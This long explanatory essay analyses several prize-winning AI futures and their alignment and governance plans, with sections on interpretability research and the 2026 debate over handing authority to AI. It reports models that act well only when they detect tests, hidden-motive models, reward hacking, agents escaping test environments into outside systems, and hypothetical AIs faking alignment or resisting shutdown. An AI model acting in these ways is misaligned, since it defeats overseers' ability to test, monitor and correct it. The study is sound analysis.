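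A harder objection is that demonstrating an AI's danger also demonstrates its power. In 1945 the United States showed the world what an atomic bomb could do, and four years later the Soviet Union tested its own. An AI that expects to wipe out humanity is different because it would kill its owners too, so no country gains by having one. But leaders would need to believe this about every AI they could build soon, not only the one demonstrated. If a government thinks its engineers can fix the problem in six months, the demonstration might persuade it to hurry.

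Yass also relied on virtual reality to bring researchers together. By 2037 the average user in his world spends almost 90 percent of waking hours in it, through ordinary-looking glasses. He wondered whether an arms race would still be possible once everyone was in effect in the same room. It probably would, because people who share an office can keep secrets from one another, and researchers in rival countries would have much stronger reasons to.

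Before the contest, he had seen no solution to the geopolitical problem and could only hope that companies would do the right thing. The contest led him to what he called one potential solution, with "no guarantee" that it would work. If the demonstration failed to move world leaders, he wrote, readers should come back and talk to him, because he might have something else.

This step also counts as explained, if less securely than the first, because it depends on how frightened leaders would react.

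### Building the aligned AI

The alliance then gathers many of the world's best thinkers in highly secure virtual spaces, where they build a safe AGI. Yass leaves the method to these thinkers and does not say what it is.

In the interview he said he would want the makers of such a system to tell it to work out what humans and animals want and then do that, because if they wrote down a list of human values they would probably get it wrong. He also thought that if people could make an AI much cleverer than themselves that did not seek power, they could use it to help them build the final one properly. Both aims are sensible, and plenty of alignment researchers would share them, but neither includes a way to make an AI adopt the aim it is given, which is most of the problem.

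The alliance also has no good way of knowing when it has succeeded. A reassuring answer from demoncatting is weak evidence, and the alliance's AI will be more capable than any inspected before it. The researchers have no competitors and have had more time and money than a company in a race would have had, but when they switch the AI on, they still have to hope that it is safe.

### Equal shares and handing control back

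The alliance deals with the arms-race part of the power problem, but Yass realised shortly before the deadline that inspectors who could find every AI project would also expose every other secret technology programme. He distinguished between a police state and a society in which the watchers are themselves accountable, and he clearly wanted the second, but mandatory membership of an alliance could produce either.

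In Yass's world, every human also receives an equal share of humanity's future resources, which he called the cosmic endowment. Wealth is reset, and everyone gets access to the best possible financial advice. Yass thought this might keep the distribution fair indefinitely, but he was unsure whether people would need to keep redistributing wealth, and he did not claim to know exactly how the shares would work.

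In the story, delegates to the AWSAI Cooperative Bargaining Convention agree on a way of combining everybody's preferences after a week of relaxed discussion. Yass listed this among the jokes in his entry and wrote that he had never stopped laughing at the line. He did not want to predict endless controversy in case doing so helped cause it. The entry therefore also delegates the question of how to share power, leaving it to the convention.

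The convention takes its name from cooperative bargaining theory, the mathematical study of how people who want different things can reach agreement. The theory shows why equal shares are difficult. In the mathematician John Nash's solution, two parties choose the division that maximises the product of their gains, meaning what each receives beyond what it would have had without a deal. Suppose two countries are dividing 100 units of future resources. If each would get nothing without a deal, they split the resources 50–50. If one could get 40 units without a deal and the other would still get nothing, the product is (x − 40)(100 − x), where x is the stronger country's share. This is largest when x is 70, so the stronger country gets 70 units and the weaker one gets 30.

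Yass's demonstration could help here in a way he did not mention. If it convinces both countries that going it alone means death, neither has an acceptable alternative to cooperating, and an equal split becomes much easier to agree on. But once somebody has a working AI, they have an excellent alternative to sharing, so the parties need to make the agreement binding before the alliance finishes its work.

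Yass thinks the question of who is in charge afterwards no longer applies. The aligned AI starts out more powerful than everyone else combined, but it takes in each person's wishes so thoroughly that it stops being a separate agent. He called what remains Peace. In the interview, he said that people give the AI control, and if it really has their interests at heart, "it hands the control right back."

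Yass's answer on control assumes that the whole alignment problem has been solved, which is the condition set by the "if" in that sentence. It also leaves people dependent on the AI's goodwill. They are better off with an AI that regularly returns control to them than with one that keeps it, but they are still not in charge unless they can demand control back. Yass wondered whether the combined will of humanity might need a reserve power to disempower a tiny minority, if weapons ever let a small group exterminate everyone else, but someone would have to decide who belonged to that minority.

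A commenter signing as Theodore complained that a winning entry ought to be about replacing capitalism. Yass replied that most people should probably keep working on social and economic reforms, but he did not expect such reforms to be a particularly important part of this history and thought it would have been dishonest to write as if they were.

### What researchers can now read inside a model

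Yass expected demoncatting to turn out to be the same project as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems. His tools did not exist in 2022, but researchers have since built some that do part of what he described.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and then turns these back into text. Anything the model computes but does not write down is somewhere in the activations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes an early sign that this matters for safety. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted from its activations a pattern associated with awareness of being tested, the rate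 rose to roughly 8 percent.

This result supports both Yass's method and his doubt about it. The researchers found the problem by working on the model's internals, and the model did behave better when it recognised a test. But the model expected people to judge its behaviour. The experiment did not test the case Yass had doubts about, a system that expects people to read its thoughts.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) describes a method for turning a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, into English. One copy of the model receives an activation and writes a description of it. A second copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. The researchers train the two copies together, scoring them on how closely the reconstruction matches the original.

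Anthropic used this to look for suspicions that its models had not voiced, and found signs of them. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs 16 percent of the time that Claude suspected it was being tested, though it never wrote this down. The figure was 26 percent on a popular set of coding problems and below 1 percent in real conversations with users.

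The researchers also trained a small model to have a hidden motive, which made it do odd things such as adding chocolate to every recipe, and had automated auditors try to identify the motive. Without seeing the training data that had implanted it, auditors with the new tool succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for those without the tool. This is a large improvement, but auditors with the tool still failed at least 85 percent of the time, on a model that was not built to resist them. A low success rate was enough for Yass, who needed only an occasional alarm, but nobody should release a powerful AI on the grounds that a tool like this found nothing.

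The tool also makes things up. In one case it reported a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that training rewards only a good reconstruction, and that nothing in it directly encourages faithful descriptions. They checked their main findings by independent methods. This weakness would be particularly awkward for Yass's plan, because the tool could also invent a confession, and a sceptical government would be right to point this out.

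Other tools reveal less about a model but may be easier to run. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved one that identifies the concepts a model is using in its middle layers, partway between input and output. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that models show a clear internal signal when they cheat on tasks, and that simple detectors can pick it up in real time.

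All of these tools read a model's computations while it performs a task. Yass wanted to question a model without it detecting that it was being questioned. Researchers could type his question about the year 3045 into a model and read its activations as it answers, but the model would then detect the question.

Researchers disagree about Yass's assumption that an AI's knowledge will be legible. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to practical problems on which they could measure progress. Cammarata is much more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread early evidence as showing that networks jumble unrelated concepts together, and that people can now understand most neurons even in very large models. He calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, Yass's first step is easier than most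 researchers thought in 2022.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar turn to DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team was moving away from trying to fully explain how networks work and towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that reading what models write is becoming a less dependable way to supervise them. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey reported that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable and that Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on such tools, though the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The British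 government's AI Security Institute had warned a day earlier, in its *Technical primer* (2026), that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful techniques could get worse as AI develops.

Someone also has to use the tools for reading a model's expectations. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) reviewed OpenAI's 51-page report and a 91-page report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and found no sign that anyone had examined the main model's activations. METR's investigators could not query that model at all, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

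## Core Central: one AI system for the whole world

Core Central, one of the two worlds that won second prize, also depends on people being able to look inside an AI. Its seven authors all worked at the University of Cambridge, in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), or both. John Burden, who belonged to both, studies how to assess the power and risks of AI systems, and Henry Shevlin studies questions such as whether an AI could be conscious. The other authors knew about ethics, policy, infrastructure and risk communication.

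By 2045 in this entry's world, a single AGI system helps run every government on Earth, and the countries are about to vote on merging into one.

### How the Cores work

The AGI consists of many linked parts called Cores. According to CSER's summary of the world, the chief one, Core Central, is in the largest supercomputer ever built, under a part of Antarctica that no country claims. Core Central directs Cores for continents and regions, and others that specialise in fields such as health or education. When CSER announced that the team had reached the final, Burden explained that regional Cores gather information and assign local work, and specialised Cores decide how to do it.

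The Cores act largely on their own because messages take time to travel. A signal through optical fibre from that part of Antarctica to London and back would take about a sixth of a second, and an ordinary processor can run several hundred million steps in that time. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *What if global challenges led to a more centralized world?*, Burden and Shevlin compared the arrangement to an octopus, which has much of its brain in its arms.

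Most people rarely notice the Cores, which are too alien to talk to. They deal instead with Avatars, which are friendly AI characters, often with bodies. Avatars work as teachers, doctors, therapists and diplomats, and they exchange information with the Cores almost constantly.

The team wanted a single AGI because two might clash. Both could be trying to help humanity and still fight over small differences in their values, with people caught in the conflict. This worry is reasonable, but it also applies within the Core system. A health Core and an education Core that act largely on their own could develop different values, and the more independence they have, the longer Core Central may take to notice.

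Somebody also has to stop other people from building a second AGI. Burden and Shevlin expected technology companies to ask why they couldn't make one, and thought answering them would require proper outreach. Outreach alone probably wouldn't stop a company that expects to earn billions from a rival system. That would take a law against building one and someone who can enforce it in every country.

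### How governments come to depend on them

Countries in this world first form larger unions for trade. The European Union becomes more like a federation, and similar unions grow in South America and Africa. Governments then bring the Cores into their administrations because the Cores raise living standards. A leader who refuses has to explain to voters why the neighbours are doing so much better, so each country that joins makes it harder for the rest to stay out. By 2043, three years after AGI arrives, every government has joined. They join out of self-interest rather than through a treaty like the Delhi Accords in Peace Through Prophecy, another prize-winning world.

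This explains well why a democracy would join. But the interviewees also thought that dictators would lose their unchecked power, and dictators don't have to worry much about voters. North Korea's government has watched for decades as South Korea grew far richer, and hasn't copied it, so three years is a short time for the last dictatorship to give in.

The entry follows the contest's rule about a balance of power only formally, since the countries have not yet merged by the end of the timeline but all govern with the help of the same AI. One interviewee expected the merger itself to change fairly little, comparing it to the EU federalising after its economies had already integrated.

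### What the alignment money bought

CSER mentions the institution that oversees the Cores, but credits the good outcome more to a vast increase in funding for alignment research from the late 2020s onwards. Several runaway-AI scares had pushed people towards this research. To illustrate such a scare, the interviewees retold a story by the video-maker Tom Scott, in which a company builds an AI to remove unlicensed music from the internet. Because people also carry unlicensed music in their heads, the AI deletes decades of songs from everyone's memory, then prevents anyone from switching it off.

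Raising funding is an action that a real government could copy. Whether the money is enough depends on a background condition, which is how much of the work money can speed up. Suppose solving alignment would take 20 years at the old level of funding, and ten times the money makes half of the work go ten times faster. That half then takes one year instead of ten, so the whole job takes 11 years, and researchers who start in 2028 finish in 2039, just before AGI arrives. If money can speed up only 30 percent of the work, the job takes 14.6 years and they finish in 2042, which is too late.

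The scares also involve some luck, since they have to frighten people enough to change their priorities without doing irreparable damage. Kokotajlo had warned that writers would be tempted to assume such useful warning shots. Real ones can have some effect. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that OpenAI said it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training environment. But a pause at one company is much less than the worldwide change of priorities in the story.

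Two technical advances come before safe AGI in this world. Researchers work out the general pattern of connections in the human mind, without copying any particular person, and use it as the architecture for an AI that they then train and align. This architecture lets them use intent analysis, a method for finding out what the AI is trying to do. The team drew on the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what people want, even if it sometimes fails.

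The interviewees wanted intent analysis to reveal the AI's plan as well as its goal. The music AI could truthfully report that its goal was to protect songwriters, and most people would approve. If it also had to report its plan to remove neurons from everyone's brain, somebody would stop it.

This improves on asking about goals, but it can miss things that Yass's method in To Light would catch. An AI that planned to dam a valley might intend only to generate electricity, while expecting to drown a village. Yass would ask it what the valley will look like afterwards. An engineer reading its plan would have to notice the threat to the village unaided. Such effects are easy to notice with one dam, but much harder to notice in a plan for a continent's economy.

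Burden and Shevlin knew of worse problems, such as that an AI might deceive itself about its intentions, or pretend to be aligned until it was sure that nobody was testing it. Researchers could try to keep the AI unsure whether it was being tested, but they would then have to fool something that may be cleverer than they are. The interviewees acknowledged that nobody yet had the technical details of intent analysis, which made it hard to discuss.

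The brain-like design doesn't obviously help, since humans have human minds and still deceive each other. It is also hard to reconcile with Cores that are too alien for people to deal with directly. Today's leading AI systems grew out of language models instead, so anyone who wanted to borrow intent analysis would need a different reason to expect it to work.

The alignment answer therefore counts as delegated. The team named a research programme and what it produced, but not how the product works or what evidence convinced people to switch on the first AGI. By 2045 people in the scenario had five years of good behaviour as evidence, but an AI waiting to pursue different goals would have behaved well too.

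### An overseer that an AI created

Shortly after the Cores appear, an AI creates the Preservation and Alignment Organisation (PAO), a specialised agency of the United Nations. It is the first social institution that an AI has created. About 10,000 humans work there alongside parts of the AI system, watching for Cores that drift from their purpose. Its Alignment Corroboration Officers, some human and some Avatars, make sure that Core Central takes account of values and cultures from around the world.

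The interviewees said the PAO can keep an aligned system aligned but cannot align it in the first place, because an AI with any goal has a reason to resist having that goal changed. If people gave it a new goal, it would achieve less of its current one.

The same reasoning applies to the PAO's origin. An aligned AI would probably create an overseer so that people could catch its mistakes, and a deceptive one might do so to gain their trust. If both would do it, the PAO's creation is almost no evidence of whether this AI is aligned.

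An oversight institution can still be useful when the party it oversees helped set it up. Companies choose their auditors, but outsiders write the accounting rules and can prosecute an auditor who signs false accounts. The UN's member governments would be the outsiders for the PAO, but by 2043 all of them rely on the Cores. The PAO's Avatar officers also receive instructions from the Cores. A human officer who suspected Core Central of wrongdoing would be working beside colleagues in constant contact with it.

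One of the entry's short stories contains a possible remedy. In it, some people fight to keep local AIs that are less intelligent than the Cores but independent of them. Human officers could use these AIs to check what the Cores tell them. The interviewees treated the wish for separate AIs mainly as discontent. They hoped people would address whatever caused it, and accepted that nobody can please everyone.

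### Who can overrule Core Central

If a Core becomes misaligned, Core Central probably removes it, as a body destroys a cancer. The interviewer asked about a harmless Core that only wanted to write the most beautiful music. One reply was that it might get a new role, though the other Cores would want to know why its goals had changed, since a Core that drifts from education to gardening might later drift from gardening to murder. The interviewee also noted that the team had never given the AI's own existence any value, so Core Central might not hesitate to destroy part of itself.

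Nobody in the team's account can do the same to Core Central. One interviewee hoped for checks and balances, with the AI restraining the worst of humanity and people restraining the AI, but described no vote, court or switch that would let people overrule it.

Such disagreements seem likely because Core Central has its own aims. It tries to reduce inequality and remove barriers between people that it considers arbitrary, and it may do unpopular things in the hope that people will later accept them. Suppose people in a region want their schools to teach in the local language, but Core Central calculates that a common language would make the region richer. An Alignment Corroboration Officer can make sure Core Central knows what they want, but the job, as the team described it, does not include telling Core Central to stop.

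Part of the difficulty is measurement. People in this world argue over whether anyone can quantify what is good for humans, and the interviewees knew of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people start aiming at it. They hoped the Cores could avoid this problem by taking many things into account, which should help against crude mistakes. For example, a school that has to raise grades, attendance and parents' satisfaction together can't do it merely by making exams easier. But a system much cleverer than its inspectors could find ways to improve a hundred measures without improving children's lives.

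One of the interviewees had assumed while writing that individuals can refuse to share their data, although people who take part may get more benefits. He expects the Cores to use techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that nobody can learn much about any one person. This protects people from nosy neighbours and some leaks, but does little to protect them from a ruler, who can govern very effectively with accurate information about the population as a whole.

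The entry explains how countries come together, though the dictators are a weak point in that explanation. It leaves the question of who controls the AI afterwards to the PAO. If the original alignment failed, the PAO would be poorly placed to fix it.

### What seven experts agreed on

Burden recalled that the team members had very different views of the world, and perhaps even of what a desirable AI would look like. According to Shevlin, they began by working on separate parts and then had to fit them together. He thought this made their fictional world more realistic, because it had no single tidy story. It may also have left some details that don't quite match, such as an AI that is brain-like but too alien for people to talk to.

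Lara Mani, who had brought the team together, said they worried about treating every region alike and included the smaller Cores partly to serve local needs. She called unification a nice goal given the contest's request for hopeful futures, but did not know how realistic it was. Some of the team had never tried to think optimistically about the subject before, and they held back for much of the process.

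In Burden and Shevlin's interview, one of them expressed stronger doubts. He said a united world could be very helpful and very risky, with totalitarianism among the risks. He was also still unsure how he felt about the power disparity between countries that adopt the Cores and neighbours that don't.

Yass, working alone, described an alignment procedure in enough detail for other people to find mistakes in it. Core Central has nothing comparable, despite its team's expertise. It does address how to supervise a working AGI, whereas the Future of Life Institute describes Hall of Mirrors, a third-prize world, as one where people keep AGI at a distance and narrow AI changes society instead. The Cambridge team's knowledge shows most in the interview, where Burden and Shevlin raised deceptive alignment and explained the limits of their own institution. Only some of the seven members specialised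 in AI, and they had the same 250-word limit. Still, people who knew the field this well left the central step to future researchers, probably because nobody knew how to do it.

### The November 2026 argument over handing over decisions

In November 2026, people at leading AI companies argued publicly over whether humanity should hand authority to AI, much as the governments in Core Central do. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

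Mills also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei had said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but he also said that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

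Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote in his reply that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He considered handing governance to AI a terrible idea but had mixed views on letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He also thought that people might need to limit how independently AI builds the next AI. Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that he had not addressed his previous remarks on the topic.

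Amodei's rivals took much the same position on governance. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also called a gradual handover a terrible idea. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with Amodei about the slogans.

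Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. As Constantin pointed out, OpenAI did not say where that limit should be, who would check or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

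Core Central would probably fail such a test, since its people find the Cores incomprehensible. It would also be hard to defend under Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks, although its governments may never notice that they have let the Cores govern. A finance minister who asks an AI to draft a budget has given it a task. But if the drafts are so good that the minister signs every one, and after a few years nobody in the ministry could write a budget without the AI, then it is in effect setting the country's taxes, even though the minister can still legally refuse to sign.

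Some observers doubt that the companies have an alternative to a handover. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, says that many people in the industry expect AI to take over more and more of government and business, which he calls the silent consensus. In a Harvard lecture, he said that they share a sense that this is inevitable, not a belief that it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found Amodei's denial consistent with his public record. But he thought that the companies had no better plan than a handover, and that every alternative he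 knew of was at least as bad, except not building superintelligence at all.

The people in Core Central get to vote on the final merger. By then every government has relied on the Cores for about two years, and a country that votes no must still decide whether it can manage without them.

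## Peace Through Prophecy: better government first

Governments in Peace Through Prophecy adopt AI to make their countries richer, but it also makes them better at governing, which later helps them deal with more dangerous AI. Governments in Core Central adopt AI for the same reason and end up unable to manage without it. Jackson Wagner, an engineer who works on satellite navigation, built Peace Through Prophecy with Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley. The Future of Life Institute calls it a second-place entry. In its notes on all eight winners, the institute gives Core Central and a world called Crossing Points the same rank, although it had announced only two second prizes.

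Wagner (2022), in *[Fiction] Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045*, argued that humanity can't develop AI safely because it is too bad at agreeing on goals and carrying out big projects. His main evidence was Covid. He quoted the writer Gwern Branwen, who called the pandemic an existential risk on easy mode. Experts had warned of a pandemic for decades, Covid resembled earlier disasters, and cheap countermeasures worked, yet most of the world failed.

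Many people who worry about AI hope that somebody will build an aligned superintelligence first and use it to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Wagner thought this was a decent plan, but that it might work less well if many developers had AI of similar ability. His team wrote about an alternative in which governments cooperate to give researchers more time to work on alignment, which they still have to solve eventually.

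### Automated offices and competing governments

The story begins with a Chinese campaign in 2024 that encourages local governments to automate their paperwork with AI. Most provinces make mild reforms similar to Estonia's online public services, but a few go further. They let AI models of the economy adjust some tax rates, use AI research assistants to weigh the costs and benefits of policies, or combine AI with prediction markets.

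The experiments go better than anyone expects, and they spread. Even weak AI makes accurate, large-scale forecasting, planning and administration cheap. Neighbouring cities and rival superpowers copy whatever seems to bring growth. Each better way of making decisions also makes it easier for a government to adopt the next, because a new prediction market might indicate that the voting system should change.

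Governments need to know which reforms work before they copy them, but growth figures are noisy. Suppose a reform adds half a percentage point a year to a province's growth, while luck typically moves growth up or down by two points a year. After ten years, the reform has added about 5 percent to the province's economy, but luck has typically raised or lowered it by about 6 percent, so one province's results are weak evidence. If 15 provinces adopt the reform and 15 similar ones don't, luck typically moves the gap between the two averages by only 2.3 percent, and the reform's effect starts to become detectable. A country with many provinces is therefore a sensible place to start, but gathering the first round of evidence could take most of the 14 years before the story's crisis in 2038.

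Leaders also have to accept reforms that reduce their power. Wagner knew how hard this was from charter cities, which are new cities that can write many of their own rules. His world includes them too. The economist Paul Romer worked on plans for charter cities in Madagascar and Honduras at the invitation of each country's president. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Wagner recounted that the first project fell apart when voters removed the president's party. Honduras passed a law after years of wrangling, but Romer distanced himself from the result and said that corporate interests had corrupted his idea.

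Wagner accepted that the worst-governed countries would never allow a charter city, but thought reform was possible in the many countries whose governments were neither terrible nor excellent. He also reported that charter city advocates hoped a few successes would make the politics easier. His fictional reforms speed up in the same way, but their first successes come almost by accident.

### Prediction markets and futarchy

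In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose value depends on future events. If a contract pays $1 when a bridge opens on time and trades at 70 cents, the traders think there is roughly a 70 percent chance that it will. An engineer who has seen the site and puts the chance at 90 percent can expect to make 20 cents on each contract she buys at that price. Her buying pushes the price up, so other people learn something from the price.

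The economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, a system of government based on prediction markets. His motto for it, according to the online forum LessWrong, is "Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs". Citizens vote on which outcomes to pursue, traders bet on how well each policy would achieve them, and the government adopts the policies with the best forecasts. Bets on the adopted policies pay out once the results are known.

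In Wagner's world, the United States has a version of futarchy. Voters still elect Congress, but it debates an index made up of measures such as life expectancy, social trust and GDP instead of passing laws or budgets directly. A proposed law must be easy to understand, respect people's rights and stay within a few other limits. If it does, and prediction markets forecast that it would raise the index, it passes automatically.

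An invented example is a law that allows planes to fly over cities at night. Traders bet on what the index will be in five years if the law passes and, in a separate market, on what it will be if the law fails. Traders in the market whose condition isn't met get their money back. The difference between the two prices is the law's forecast effect on the index. For simplicity, the table splits this effect into three measures, each scored in points.

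| Measure | Forecast effect | Congress's current weights | Less weight on GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | −0.5 | 0.5 × −0.5 = −0.25 | 0.6 × −0.5 = −0.30 |
| Social trust | −1 | 0.3 × −1 = −0.30 | 0.3 × −1 = −0.30 |
| GDP | +4 | 0.2 × 4 = +0.80 | 0.1 × 4 = +0.40 |
| Whole index | | +0.25, so the law passes | −0.20, so the law fails |

The traders make the same forecasts in both cases, and Congress decides the outcome by choosing the weights. Elected politicians therefore keep a lot of power under futarchy, but they have to use it before they know which laws it will affect.

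### Where the markets could go wrong

An airline that would gain $10 billion from the law could spend $100 million pushing up the law's forecast. Other traders would then have a reason to bet against the airline and take its money. This safeguard works well in a large market with many informed traders, but poorly in a market on an obscure clause that few people have read.

Distant events cause another problem for markets that use real money, because bets on them tie up that money for years. If savings earn 5 percent a year, a trader who is certain that a contract will pay $1 in 15 years should pay only 48 cents for it today, unless the market pays interest on her stake. In the comments under the Future of Life Institute's announcement of the contest, one reader made this complaint about Metaculus, saying that only fools would make such long bets. Aguirre replied that Metaculus forecasters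 have no assets to tie up.

Markets would work worst for laws that could get everyone killed. Suppose the index will be 110 if Congress keeps its rules on AI. Relaxing them has a 90 percent chance of raising the index to 120 and a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, which counts as zero. The expected value of relaxing the rules is 0.9 × 120 = 108, so Congress should keep them. But a trader who buys a contract on the relaxed rules can collect only if she survives, in which case the index will be 120. She will therefore pay up to 120, and market prices will favor relaxing the rules.

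Congress could instead ask traders to forecast something people will live to see, such as the number of dangerous failures inspectors will find over the next two years. Congress would need to know beforehand which failures to count.

In January 2023, a reader commented on Wagner's post and cited *Issues with Futarchy*, a 2021 essay by Vaintrob. According to the reader, the essay's main conclusion was that the effective altruism community, which tries to do as much good as it can with limited resources, should not spend any of those resources on promoting futarchy.

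Wagner had taken nearly the opposite view in the post itself. He didn't think people could wait for better institutions to appear, because ideas like futarchy need supporters who can persuade organisations to try them, find out where they work best and expand their use. He also commented on the forum that he knew of no big organisation devoted to spreading prediction markets, which he considered one of the most promising areas for large systemic change.

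If Vaintrob is right, the story's American reforms are a poor model, but much of the story could work without them. A government can treat a market's forecast as advice and still make its own decision, and the Chinese provinces make their first reforms without letting traders decide any laws. The later steps require only that governments notice a serious danger and respond competently.

### The Flash Crash War

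During the 2030s, governments in this world grow more worried about the power of AI. They rush to nationalise most of the top research organisations, and some restrict access to supercomputers. But they compete to control AI and pay too little attention to aligning it. Their armed forces also compete, and build AI deep into their operations.

In 2038, AI systems on both sides of the South China Sea react to ambiguous manoeuvres by advising their commanders to act more aggressively. Each side's response triggers warnings from the other side's AI, and forces start moving quickly and sometimes bizarrely. For about a day, the United States and China each believe that the other is invading. High-level talks end the crisis, which becomes known as the Flash Crash War.

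This can happen without any of the AI systems malfunctioning. If each one advises its commander to deploy 20 percent more force than the other side just deployed, and the two sides alternate with one response every hour, the 24th response is about 80 times as large as the first deployment. Each commander may have wanted an AI that kept his forces slightly stronger than the enemy's.

The Future of Life Institute had a similar concern. Jones reported in the June 2022 newsletter that Mark Brakel, the institute's director of European policy, had described American and Chinese drone swarms facing each other in the Taiwan Strait. Brakel said that if one swarm mistook light reflecting off a drone for an attack, it could start an accidental war, or even a nuclear conflict.

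Wagner acknowledged that misalignment did not, strictly speaking, cause his war. He compared it to the stock market's flash crash of 2010, in which automated systems also reacted to one another too quickly. Regulators responded with rules that pause trading in a share when its price moves too far too fast. Governments could respond similarly to the Flash Crash War by requiring a delay between an AI's advice and the movement of any ships. Such a delay would be sensible, but it would not help align a superintelligence.

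In the story, prediction markets and AI-assisted policy analysts quickly show that the world needs to solve alignment as well. Better government matters most here, since today's governments might well do nothing beyond the delay. This step is also hard for the markets, which have to estimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened and that traders might not survive.

The Flash Crash War is also a lucky warning shot, because it frightens everyone without killing millions. In "To Light", governments cooperate because of a frightening test result instead of a war. Researchers can try to produce such a result deliberately, which nobody should do with a Flash Crash War.

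### The Delhi Accords

The superpowers adopt the Delhi Accords in 2040. These have five main provisions:

- Governments nationalise the top AI laboratories and merge them into one international Alignment Project.
- They control the supply of powerful AI much as they control uranium and long-range missiles. They nationalise chip factories and supercomputer clusters, and ban dangerous research.
- They secure things that a hostile AI could use as weapons, including nuclear command systems and the technology for making viruses.
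- They let people use weaker AI over the internet and build new applications with it, subject to approval.
- They promise to respect rights, and they cap both inequality and the speed of economic growth.

The cap on growth helps answer the objection that AGI would change the world too quickly for the three blocs to stay in balance, because people in this world deliberately slow the change. But the timing is still fortunate, as Wagner said, because governments centralise AI development a few years before anyone discovers a truly superhuman design.

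Wagner explained why rivals would sign by comparing their situation to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their place in it. He thought the far future would be so strange that no government could say what it would mean to win it, whereas everyone understands extinction.

A country that is behind would probably accept this more easily. Suppose two countries are racing for a prize worth 100, the race has a 30 percent chance of killing everyone, and cooperation would remove the danger and give each of them 50. A country with an even chance of winning can expect only 0.7 × 0.5 × 100 = 35 from racing, so it should cooperate. A country that thinks it has a 90 percent chance of winning can expect 63, so it would rather race. It would cooperate only if it became convinced that the risk of extinction was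 above about 44 percent, or that its lead was smaller than it had thought. Good forecasting might convince it of either, which is another reason for the earlier reforms.

Wagner explained how governments came to cooperate. He described why reforms spread, what frightened people, who identified the right problem, and what the superpowers agreed to do about it. A reader who doubts any of these steps can say what would have to change to make it more believable.

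But his list of provisions leaves out who directs the Alignment Project and what a member country can do if it thinks the others are using the project against it. The Accords end the arms race but only partly solve the power problem, because one organisation now holds the most capable AI in the world and can stop everyone else from building a rival.

No international body had anything like these powers in late 2026. The Future of Life Institute opened a hub on global governance that summer, and its 1 July newsletter had the heading "What does global governance of AI look like?" The ten-year delay in *AI 2040* and OpenAI's limits on superintelligence were still proposals.

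### An alignment project that has not finished

In 2045, the Alignment Project is still at work. Companies and individuals can use AI systems that are about as capable as humans, or better than humans in narrow areas, but they can't access the hardware or source code. Researchers are cautiously introducing some slightly superhuman systems for medicine and AI safety, with strict limits on their capacity. The most advanced designs stay inside highly secure laboratories.

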